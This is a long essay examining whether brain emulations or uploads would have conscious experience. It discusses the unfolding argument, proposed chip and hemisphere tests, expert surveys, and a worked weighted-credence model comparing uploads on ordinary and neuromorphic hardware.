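Doerig and colleagues think the argument doesn't apply to theories about functions. Global workspace theory, for instance, requires a system to broadcast information, and they sketch a one-way network that broadcasts it by copying it from each layer to the next. They also explain why human brains might have loops even if experience doesn't need them. One-way networks usually need many more neurons, and a brain has to fit inside a skull and run on little energy. Measures based on IIT could therefore be good at detecting consciousness in people but useless for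 computers.

### Replies from defenders of integrated information theory

IIT's supporters already accepted that loops can be unfolded, and *From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness*, which set out the 2014 version of the theory, gives an example. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) concludes that consciousness depends on what a system is, and that the same behaviour can occur with or without it.

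In their reply to the unfolding argument, Tsuchiya, Andrillon and Haun argue that we may use what we know about the inside of a human head when we compare a human with a black box, according to SelfAwarePatterns' blog post *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020). Tsuchiya is also one of Usher's co-authors, and their paper develops this into an objection to the fourth premise. Researchers could use magnetic pulses to disrupt the loops in a volunteer's visual cortex and ask whether anything looked different. They could even try it on themselves. They could interpret the answer without assuming that loops matter.

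A critic can object that the pulses disrupt both the loops and the job they do. The proper test would replace the loops with a one-way circuit that did the same job, and the volunteer would then notice no difference. Usher and colleagues accept that this limits what their experiment could show. They think it would still fairly test whether *human* consciousness needs loops, but extending the result to other systems would take a further argument.

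Their other objection is that the unfolding argument would also count against theories that aren't about loops. Block imagined a robot, now known as Blockhead, that finds every reply in an enormous table of stored answers. It could behave exactly like a thinking person without doing any thinking. If identical behaviour makes a theory about loops untestable, it should also make global workspace theory untestable, since a table could give the same answers as a workspace. Kleiner and Hoel prove a general version of this result in *Falsification and consciousness* (2021). It applies to almost every current theory, as long as the theory's predictions and the reports used to check them rest on independent data.

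Usher and colleagues quote the reply that a lookup table would count as a workspace if a workspace is defined by its function. They answer that this definition makes the theory behaviourist, because functionalists care about how a system gets from a question to an answer. I think this objection succeeds. Anyone who cares whether a system thinks or looks up its answers already believes that internal differences can matter when outward behaviour is the same.

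There is also a practical objection. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* points out that unfolding even a few hundred milliseconds of a human brain's activity might take more than astronomical resources, and that unfolded networks tend to behave differently from the originals once someone interferes with them. But Usher and colleagues describe a later version of the argument that needs no unfolding, because it replaces the one-way network with a robot controlled by a computer simulation of a real brain, which is more or less an upload with a body.

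That version of the argument applies directly to uploads. If IIT is right, an upload on an ordinary computer doesn't have the original person's experiences, but no conversation with it could confirm this. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument* that if experience has no effect on what people report, we can't trust the reports of experience on which IIT is based. This is a serious problem for IIT, but it doesn't show that the upload feels anything, because an experiment that can't detect a lack of experience can't confirm experience either.

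### Biology that makes no difference to behaviour

Doerig later applied the same reasoning to biological naturalism in work with Klatzmann. They divide its versions by whether each implies that living things can process information in ways that machines can't.

On what Klatzmann and Doerig call Type A views, living things have no such advantage. A machine could process information just as a brain does and still feel nothing because it was made of the wrong material. They compare this with a logic gate, which someone could build from electrical parts or water pipes. Both gates do the same job, but on a Type A view the difference between wires and pipes could decide whether there is any experience.

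Suppose surgeons replace a part of someone's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information in the same way. A Type A theorist must expect the patient to say the same things as before, so Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that no test could show a change in the patient's experience.

On Type B views, biology matters because it can do something machines can't. Their supporters must show both that only living things have this ability and that consciousness depends on it. Klatzmann and Doerig find that existing research tends to address only one of these. The experiments on dendrites, for instance, don't establish whether a machine could do what dendrites do. Other features would be extremely hard to build into a machine, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them.

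They use the weather to explain why it might not matter that brains change continuously and digital computers don't. The atmosphere also changes continuously, and it is chaotic, so a computer's rounding errors soon ruin its forecast for a particular day. Climate models still predict the weather's general behaviour fairly well. A simulated brain might similarly have different thoughts from the original on a given afternoon and still work in the same way. Someone who thinks continuous change matters for consciousness has to say what it contributes and predict when people will be conscious.

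Some views could be either type. For example, Seth's claim that experience needs self-production is Type B if keeping itself alive gives an organism an ability that affects conscious processing. Otherwise it is Type A.

Not every Type B view is testable, though. Living neurons might process information in a special way that never affects what anyone says or does. A view that experience depends on this processing would be Type B by definition, but experiments couldn't support it, just as they couldn't support a Type A view. A view is testable when the feature it says experience depends on affects people's reports, not just information processing somewhere in the brain.

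### An untestable view could be true

A Type A theorist's best answer is that a claim can be true even if nobody can test it. Julius Caesar had a definite number of hairs on his head when he died, although nobody can count them now. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that a Type A view could be true in principle, and object only that science can do nothing with it. Similarly, *From cacophony to hierarchy* excludes views on which nobody could ever discover which physical systems have which experiences, for reasons of method and not because they must be false.

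The comparison with Caesar slightly understates the difficulty. Somebody could have counted his hairs while he was alive, but it is hard to describe any observation that would show whether a perfect functional copy of a person felt anything.

Usher and colleagues offer a better defence, although of theories about connections rather than Type A views. They argue that scientists don't have to verify every statement in a theory individually, and that scientists also judge a theory by whether it is simple, fits what else they know and keeps leading to useful research. Suppose researchers found that human experience always occurred together with a particular electrochemical process, and proposed a simple theory that the two were the same thing. The theory would imply that a purely electronic upload felt nothing. Someone might reasonably accept this without a direct test because the theory worked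 so well for humans.

But a functionalist could propose an equally simple theory on which experience is whatever that process *does*. Both theories would fit every experiment on humans and disagree only about cases like the upload. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that the problem is general, and that science can neither establish nor rule out consciousness in an AI system because all scientific instruments measure from the outside.

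Type A views are also hard to reconcile with the brain-research claim. If the material matters regardless of what it does, brain research can't reveal whether the crucial material is potassium ions, mitochondria, water or something else, because replacing any of these with something that did exactly the same job would leave the person's reports unchanged. So someone who thinks brain research will identify the crucial features should hope that a Type B view is true.

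Someone deciding whether to let a laboratory slice up their brain still has good reason to care whether a Type A view is true, even if nobody can test it.

### Schneider's chip test

The philosopher Susan Schneider proposes a test that relies on people examining their own experience. In Big Think's *Artificial You*, she describes someone who is about to have a microchip replace part of the brain that underlies conscious experience. Surgeons would replace one small part at a time, and after each operation the person would check whether anything was missing, such as part of the visual field. If something was, the surgeons would stop. If they finished without any reported loss, that kind of chip would pass the test.

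The set-up resembles Chalmers' argument about replacing neurons, but Chalmers assumes that the chips do exactly what the neurons did, so the person can't report a change. Schneider expects real chips to differ from neurons in their finest details, so the result isn't certain in advance. One failure might only mean that a chip was badly made. Only a long series of failures, despite improving engineering, would suggest that silicon itself was the problem.

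Schneider doubts the reports of someone whose whole brain is silicon but trusts those of someone who has just received one small chip. Udell and Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, argue that this combination is unjustified. Suppose that one region of the brain produces the feeling of thirst, and that when you ask yourself whether you are thirsty, another region sends it a query. If a good chip replaced the first region, it would return the usual signal, and you would sincerely report feeling thirsty even if the chip produced no such feeling. Doing the surgery slowly wouldn't prevent this mistake, because people can become mistaken gradually.

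They call this an audience problem, because people who already trust silicon don't need the test and people who distrust it have little reason to believe the results. They do see a more modest use for the test, which could check whether the chips preserve the brain's internal organisation. That organisation matters on some theories, and outward behaviour might not reveal it.

A reported loss of experience would probably teach researchers more than a success. Suppose a chip sent all the right spikes and the patient still said that colours had faded. The neurons it replaced must then have affected the rest of the brain in some other way, perhaps through nitric oxide or electric fields. The surgeons could add that effect to the chip and see whether the colours came back. If the colours returned, researchers would have learned more about the role of those neurons, but they still wouldn't know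 whether a chip that filled the role perfectly had any experience.

In another of Schneider's tests, a machine answers questions about ideas such as swapping bodies. The test excludes machines that have already learned how people talk about consciousness, because they could copy the answers. It would also exclude an upload of an adult, which would remember a lifetime of such talk.

### Joining a living hemisphere to an artificial one

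The neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe wants to test whether an artificial brain hemisphere is conscious by replacing half of a person's brain at once and connecting the artificial hemisphere to the living one. OIST's *Career Exploration* (2020), the abstract of a talk, explains that the idea came from Roger Sperry's work on people whose hemispheres surgeons had separated. Sperry concluded that these patients had two streams of consciousness, one in each hemisphere. Each hemisphere normally deals with the opposite half of the visual field, so Watanabe would ask whether the person saw both halves as a single scene. If they did, he would conclude that the artificial hemisphere was conscious.

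In *Creating Conscious Machines*, Watanabe (2024) proposes starting with a machine wired like a dead person's brain and training it until its activity resembles a living brain's.

The connection would be much harder to build than any existing implant. A University of Tokyo page on the project describes cutting the three bundles of fibres that join the hemispheres and inserting a flat grid with electrodes on both sides. A coating of living tissue would encourage the cut fibres to grow onto the grid. The grid would have to read from and write to every fibre that the two hemispheres need in order to share a scene. About 200 million fibres join the hemispheres, while the visual implant surgeons fitted in Illinois in May has 544 electrodes.

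The test also assumes that, in an ordinary brain, each hemisphere produces its own visual experience and these experiences then join. If one hemisphere could produce the experience of the whole scene using signals from the other, the machine might only be supplying signals, as a camera does.

Even if the assumption is right, the test has the same weakness as Schneider's. A good artificial hemisphere would send the living one the signals it had always received, so the living hemisphere would judge that the whole scene was there, whether or not the machine saw its half. Watanabe answers that you would take the test yourself and wouldn't have to rely on anyone else's report. But you would still have to rely on your own judgement that you were seeing both halves, and that judgement could be wrong in the way Block thinks Joe's could be. If half the scene was missing, the most likely explanation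 would be that the machine or the connection had sent the wrong signals.

### Removing one feature at a time

An emulation would allow experiments that nobody can do on a living brain. Researchers could save its state, show it a face and record the response. They could then restore the saved state, switch off one feature and show the emulation the same face again. If they also kept any simulated noise the same, any difference between the two responses would be due to the missing feature.

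In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Kanai and Ma (2026) suggest that researchers could disturb a feedback loop to see how perception changes, or alter the system's model of itself to see what happens to its confidence and memory. They think an upload shares the brain's relevant organisation only if its internal parts respond to such changes as the brain's would. Blockhead would fail this test, however well it talked. They conclude that an upload that matched the brain in this way would share its experiences, but this assumes that experience depends on this organisation.

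The table shows what three experiments on an emulated person could reveal.

| Change to the emulation | If its reports change | If its reports stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Stop calculating the electric fields around neurons | The fields affect what people say, so an accurate emulation needs them | A simpler emulation talks just as well, but a real field could still matter for experience |
| Replace a feedback loop with a one-way circuit that does the same job | The circuit has missed part of what the loop did | The loop isn't needed for these reports, but IIT's supporters can say that the experience has changed |
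| Move the same program to a neuromorphic machine | The new machine isn't running the program accurately | Every theory allows this, so it favours none of them |

The last row matters most for the hardware claim. Changing the software can show what a feature does, but changing only the hardware leaves the reports the same, because engineers chose hardware that would run the same program.

*Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) describes a simple experiment of this kind, in which researchers compared an artificial agent that had a model of its own attention with one that didn't. The paper notes that the experiment doesn't test the subjective side of the theory behind it. It also lists as an advantage that artificial systems allow experiments that would be unethical on living things. An emulated person would offer that advantage only if the emulation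 felt nothing, which is what researchers would be trying to find out.

### From human brains to other systems

Block calls the underlying difficulty the harder problem of consciousness. Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek*, functions much as a person does, which is a reason to think he is conscious, but we can doubt it because he is made of different materials. Block thinks we don't even know what would count as grounds for deciding. A science of consciousness based on humans could include Data only if we already knew whether he was conscious.

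Usher and colleagues see two ways to respond. One is to say nothing, for now, about systems very different from us. The other is to extend what we learn from humans, either by analogy or by looking for the theory that best explains the human evidence. An upload is an awkward case for both because it is organised more like a human than an octopus is, but its material is less like ours. Anyone arguing by analogy therefore has to decide beforehand which similarity counts.

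In *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, Shanahan (2015) recommends waiting until human-level AI exists before deciding whether to call it conscious. But people who lived with uploads might well come to treat them differently without learning much about what the uploads felt.

The brain-research claim is therefore right about where to look for features that experience might depend on. Researchers would have had little reason to suspect dendrites or the central thalamus if they hadn't studied brains that lose and regain consciousness. But brains aren't the only useful thing to study, because emulations could show more precisely than experiments on living tissue what those features do. Brain research may also be unable to establish whether a feature matters because of what it does or because of what it's made of. In an ordinary brain the two always occur together, and when a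 chip does the same job as the tissue it replaces, people disagree about whether to believe the person's reports of experience.

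## What experts believe and how to turn disagreement into a probability

No experiment can yet show whether an upload feels anything, so people deciding about uploading must rely on judgement. Several surveys have collected experts' judgements, but most were not about experience. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked researchers and forecasters about "digital minds", their term for computer systems that can have experiences. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked neuroscientists how brains store memories and whether a preserved brain holds enough information for an emulation. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports the views of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked professional philosophers 100 questions, one of them about uploading.

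| Survey | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caviola and Saad | 67 researchers, forecasters and others, February–March 2025 | How likely is it that some brain simulations could, in principle, have subjective experiences? | Median 88% |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues | 312 neuroscientists, August–October 2024 | How likely is it that a preserved brain could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memory behaviour? | Median 40%, or 62% with recordings from the same animal while alive |
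| *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* | 22 practitioners, April–June 2025 | Would emulation be revival and allow for continuity of experience? | 73% at least leaned towards yes, 23% towards no |
| PhilPapers survey | About 1,000 philosophers, autumn 2020 | Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death? | Death 54.2%, survival 27.5%, other answers 18.4% |

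### A direct question about experience

Caviola and Saad's question is the only one of these that is about experience alone. Their participants rated brain simulations slightly above a category of "other" systems, such as neuromorphic and quantum computers (85 per cent), and well above machine learning systems (70 per cent). The median for digital minds of any kind was 90 per cent, and the most common answer was 100. The mean for brain simulations was 81.3 per cent, lower than the median because some participants were much more doubtful than the rest.

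Participants who thought digital minds possible cited the gradual replacement of neurons and the idea that what matters about a brain is how it functions. Some thought it parochial to assume that only non-digital materials could support experience. Others said there is no evidence for a biological requirement, but this reason is weaker than it sounds because function and biology always occur together in ordinary brains. Sceptics said that computational functionalism is probably false, that experience might need a biological substrate, or that a theory nobody has thought of yet might rule digital minds out. Another consideration was that the fewer kinds of material can support experience, the less likely it is that computers are among them.

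The gap between 88 and 85 per cent doesn't mean that experts prefer ordinary computers to neuromorphic hardware, because the survey grouped neuromorphic hardware with quantum computers and anything else participants could think of. Several participants were unsure what this category covered, and a brain emulation on a neuromorphic chip could have gone in either category. In their written comments, some favoured neuromorphic systems, because these could more clearly replicate the relevant functions instead of arguably just simulating them.

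The wording also makes it easy to give a high number, because someone could answer 100 per cent if they thought that even one brain simulation, on some machine, could have some experience. Participants pointed out that "in principle" can mean either that the idea contains no contradiction or that the actual laws of nature allow it.

Participants were less optimistic that anyone would soon make a conscious brain simulation. When they divided 100 per cent among the kinds of digital mind that might come first, the median was 15 per cent for a brain simulation, 50 for a machine learning system and 20 for no digital mind ever. They pointed to the money going into AI and to the Human Brain Project, a large European programme whose simulation work fell short of its goals.

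### Survival, revival and memory

The PhilPapers question, as worded in PhilPeople's *Survey questions*, offers only "survival or death". A philosopher who thinks an upload would be fully conscious but a different person should answer "death". So the result doesn't show that most philosophers think uploads would lack consciousness.

Another question in the same survey gives a slight hint about whether philosophers think uploads would have experiences. It described a teletransporter that destroys your body and builds an exact copy from new matter. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* notes that 40.1 per cent called this death and 35.2 per cent survival. Both procedures replace the original with a copy, but the teletransporter's copy is biological. The share choosing "death" was 14 percentage points higher for uploading, perhaps because some philosophers doubt that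 a digital copy would feel anything. The comparison is rough because the survey put the teletransporter question to everyone, but the uploading question was required for only a sixth of participants and optional for the rest.

The philosophers also said which groups they thought had some conscious members. For future AI systems, 39.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards consciousness and 26.8 per cent rejected or leaned against it. In a newer survey by Passos-Ferreira and Chalmers, mainly about consciousness in infants, almost the same share selected future AI systems (97 respondents, or 39 per cent, according to *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, 2026). Respondents couldn't answer that they were undecided, so the other 61 per cent probably include people who weren't sure. Neither question mentions brain emulation, and someone could doubt that future chatbots will be conscious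 while expecting uploads to be.

The biostasis practitioners answered a question that combined experience with identity. Anyone who expects emulation to "allow for continuity of experience" must expect the upload to have experiences, so the 73 per cent who at least leaned that way can be counted as expecting conscious uploads. Some of the 23 per cent who leaned the other way may also have expected the upload to be conscious, but as a copy rather than the same person. The question also allowed for "a type of neuromorphic computing if necessary", so the answers are weak evidence about ordinary computers.

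One practitioner remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would remain enthusiastic. An emulation of someone with philosophical objections might be distressed to learn what it was running on. If the remark is right, a survey of the first uploads would mostly reveal what the people they were copied from had believed.

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked about information rather than experience. They defined an emulation as a digital copy of a brain's internal causal structure that behaves indistinguishably from the original. A neuroscientist could be certain that such an emulation will work and just as certain that it will feel nothing. They also assumed ideal preservation, with the brain chemically fixed before cold storage, although real procedures often go wrong.

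The answers behind the median of 40 per cent were probably split between high and low. On a closely related question, whether a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some memories, the median was 41 per cent, but the answers clustered around 10 and 75 per cent. Most of the neuroscientists (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections, but they disagreed about how much molecular detail is needed to read a memory out.

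The neuroscientists' median dates for the first emulation were 2045 for the worm *C. elegans*, 2065 for a mouse and 2125 for a human, with a 10 per cent chance of a human emulation by 2075. These forecasts are from 2024, and Asimov Press has since suggested that a human emulation is probably only a few decades away. The practitioners, who weren't asked for a date, gave an average chance of 62 per cent that emulation would ever be technically able to revive anybody preserved by 2025.

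### Who answered

Of the 46 people invited to take the practitioner survey, 22 replied. All 22 work or have worked in biostasis, and *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* acknowledges that they are likely to be more optimistic than other scientists. People who think emulation could never bring anyone back have less reason to enter the field, although preservation could also appeal to those who hope for biological repair.

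Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reduced this problem by telling neuroscientists only that the survey was about memory, so people with strong feelings about uploading had no special reason to reply. But only 12.1 per cent of the memory specialists they contacted responded, and only 7.3 per cent of a larger group from a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. People who build mathematical models of brains may find it easier than other biologists to imagine a brain running on a computer. The memory specialists were more doubtful about decoding memories, with a median estimate of 30 per cent against 50 per cent for the conference group, but there were only 33 specialists, so the difference could be due to chance.

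Caviola and Saad recruited through digital-minds research groups, academic networks and AI organisations, and they warn that their sample probably contains too many people who find digital minds plausible or important. When asked how likely digital minds were by 2040, the digital-minds researchers gave a median of 50.5 per cent, the philosophers, scientists and other academics 35 per cent, and the seven professional forecasters 15 per cent. Part of the difference may come from views about how fast technology will advance, but a survey with more forecasters would have produced a lower overall estimate.

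A larger survey of AI researchers suggests that Caviola and Saad's participants weren't unusually optimistic about digital minds arriving by 2100. It covered 582 researchers and 838 members of the American public, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026). *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the researchers' median estimate was a 70 per cent chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2100. Caviola and Saad's participants gave 65 per cent for digital minds by the same year, but they counted only systems whose capacity to be benefited or harmed is at least roughly a human's, which is a harder condition to meet. The comparison is also limited because skill at building AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness.

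People who study brains in the same building also disagree. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Ila Fiete thinks transferring consciousness could be possible, while Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how. Caitlin Lienkaemper accepts that a very detailed simulation could in principle be conscious, but says a theory's predictions for human brains might not hold for machines. Davy Deng, who works on digital models of small nervous systems, says people in Silicon Valley lean forward when brain emulation comes up, while people in Boston look suspicious.

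Even a representative survey would be limited evidence, because 67 experts who have read the same few arguments about replacing neurons don't provide 67 independent observations. Their estimates are useful mainly for showing that informed people disagree, and their reasons help show what they disagree about.

### Five levels and a weighted average

*From cacophony to hierarchy* proposes a way to get a probability without first deciding which theory is right. It sorts theories by the level of description they think experience depends on:

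1. **Behaviour**: what the system does, as seen from outside.
2. **Computation**: the algorithms it runs. Global workspace theory usually belongs here.
3. **Intrinsic causal structure**: which physical parts affect which others, as in integrated information theory.
4. **Organism**: how the system regulates and maintains itself, as in Seth's view.
5. **Organism and environment**: how it senses, moves and lives in its surroundings.

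Each level in the list determines the levels above it. For example, two systems with the same causal structure run the same algorithms, but systems can run the same algorithms without sharing a causal structure.

To use the method, you give each level a credence, a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly you believe that it is the one that decides whether a system has experiences. The five credences must add up to 1. For each level you then estimate how likely the system is to have what theories at that level consider sufficient. The overall probability is a weighted average:

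*P*(experience) = sum over the levels of (credence that the level decides) × (probability that the system has what the level requires)

The estimates for each level come from 37 indicators, such as whether a system has a model of itself or regulates its own internal condition. An indicator's strength depends on how much more often it appears in systems that have the required organisation than in systems that lack it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 per cent of systems with the right computation have a self-model and 20 per cent of other systems do. Self-models are then four times as common in systems with the right computation, so finding one in an upload would raise even odds that it has the right computation to 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent.

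Evidence at one level also affects the others. In the general version of the model, a system that has what a finer level requires has a default probability of 0.8 of also having what the next coarser level requires. If it lacks what the finer level requires, the default is 0.2. The simplest version replaces the 0.8 with certainty, so the probability that a system meets a level's requirements can only stay the same or fall from level 1 to level 5. That version fails because a completely paralysed patient can be awake and thinking while showing no behaviour.

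*From cacophony to hierarchy* applies the general version to a fly and a large language model, using illustrative indicator values. With equal credence in all five levels, the fly scores 0.913 and the language model scores 0.397, even with generous values for the model's behaviour and computation. If the evidence stays the same but 80 per cent of the credence goes to the first two levels, the scores are close, at 0.841 for the fly and 0.793 for the model. If 80 per cent goes to the last two levels instead, the scores are far apart, at 0.976 and 0.099.

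Under some theories, consciousness requires a particular material or physical process, such as electrochemical signals or a real electromagnetic field. For these theories, the model counts an indicator only if the required material or process produces it. A self-model in software would count for a computational functionalist, but not for someone who thinks the computation must happen in electrochemical tissue.

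The method has limits that matter for uploads. An indicator's strength in humans may not carry over to machines, and *From cacophony to hierarchy* says that an indicator nobody can measure in a new kind of system should leave the estimate unchanged. The model also assumes that you can't learn anything about which level decides by studying a particular system. A result of 0.5 means that you consider experience as likely as not, not that the system is half conscious.

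### An upload on two kinds of hardware

A simplified example can use three of the levels. All its numbers are invented. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.5 to computation, 0.2 to the hardware's causal structure and 0.3 to living organisation. An accurate upload on ordinary chips probably has the right computation, so it scores 0.9 there. It scores 0.05 on each of the other two, since its processors are wired very differently from a brain and nothing in the machine keeps itself alive. The probability that it has experiences is

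0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.475.

The same upload on neuromorphic hardware still scores 0.9 for computation. If each neuron has its own circuit and direct connections, it might score 0.8 for causal structure. Its score for living organisation rises only to 0.1, because the chips still don't rebuild themselves. The probability is now

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.64.

The table keeps these scores and changes only the credences.

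| Credence in computation / causal structure / living organisation | Ordinary chips | Neuromorphic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 (the example above) | 0.475 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 / 0.1 / 0.1 (mostly computation) | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 / 0.8 / 0.1 (mostly causal structure) | 0.135 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 / 0.1 / 0.8 (mostly living organisation) | 0.135 | 0.25 |

The special hardware greatly raises the probability of experiences only for people who give a lot of credence to causal structure, from 0.135 to 0.74. It raises the probability only a little for someone who mostly believes in computation, and someone who mostly believes in living organisation should doubt that either machine would have experiences.

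The scores are uncertain too. Nobody has worked out whether a neuromorphic computer would have the causal structure that integrated information theory requires. If the score for causal structure were 0.3 instead of 0.8, the probability for the neuromorphic upload in the original example would fall from 0.64 to 0.54. If the emulation were less accurate and scored 0.6 for computation, the probability for the upload on ordinary chips would fall from 0.475 to 0.325. Engineers could raise the computation score by measuring brains more accurately, whatever they believed about consciousness.

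To apply Caviola and Saad's median of 88 per cent to an upload on ordinary chips, someone using the scores above would need a credence of roughly 0.98 that computation is enough for consciousness. Even if the upload were certain to have the right computation, they would need about 0.87. Some participants may be that confident, but others probably took "in principle" to include whatever hardware turns out to be necessary. Only a third of the philosophers in the PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards functionalism about consciousness, although people can reject it as an account of what consciousness is and still expect uploads to be conscious, as Chalmers does. Anyone who isn't nearly certain that computation is enough should therefore give an upload in an ordinary data centre a lower chance than 88 per cent.
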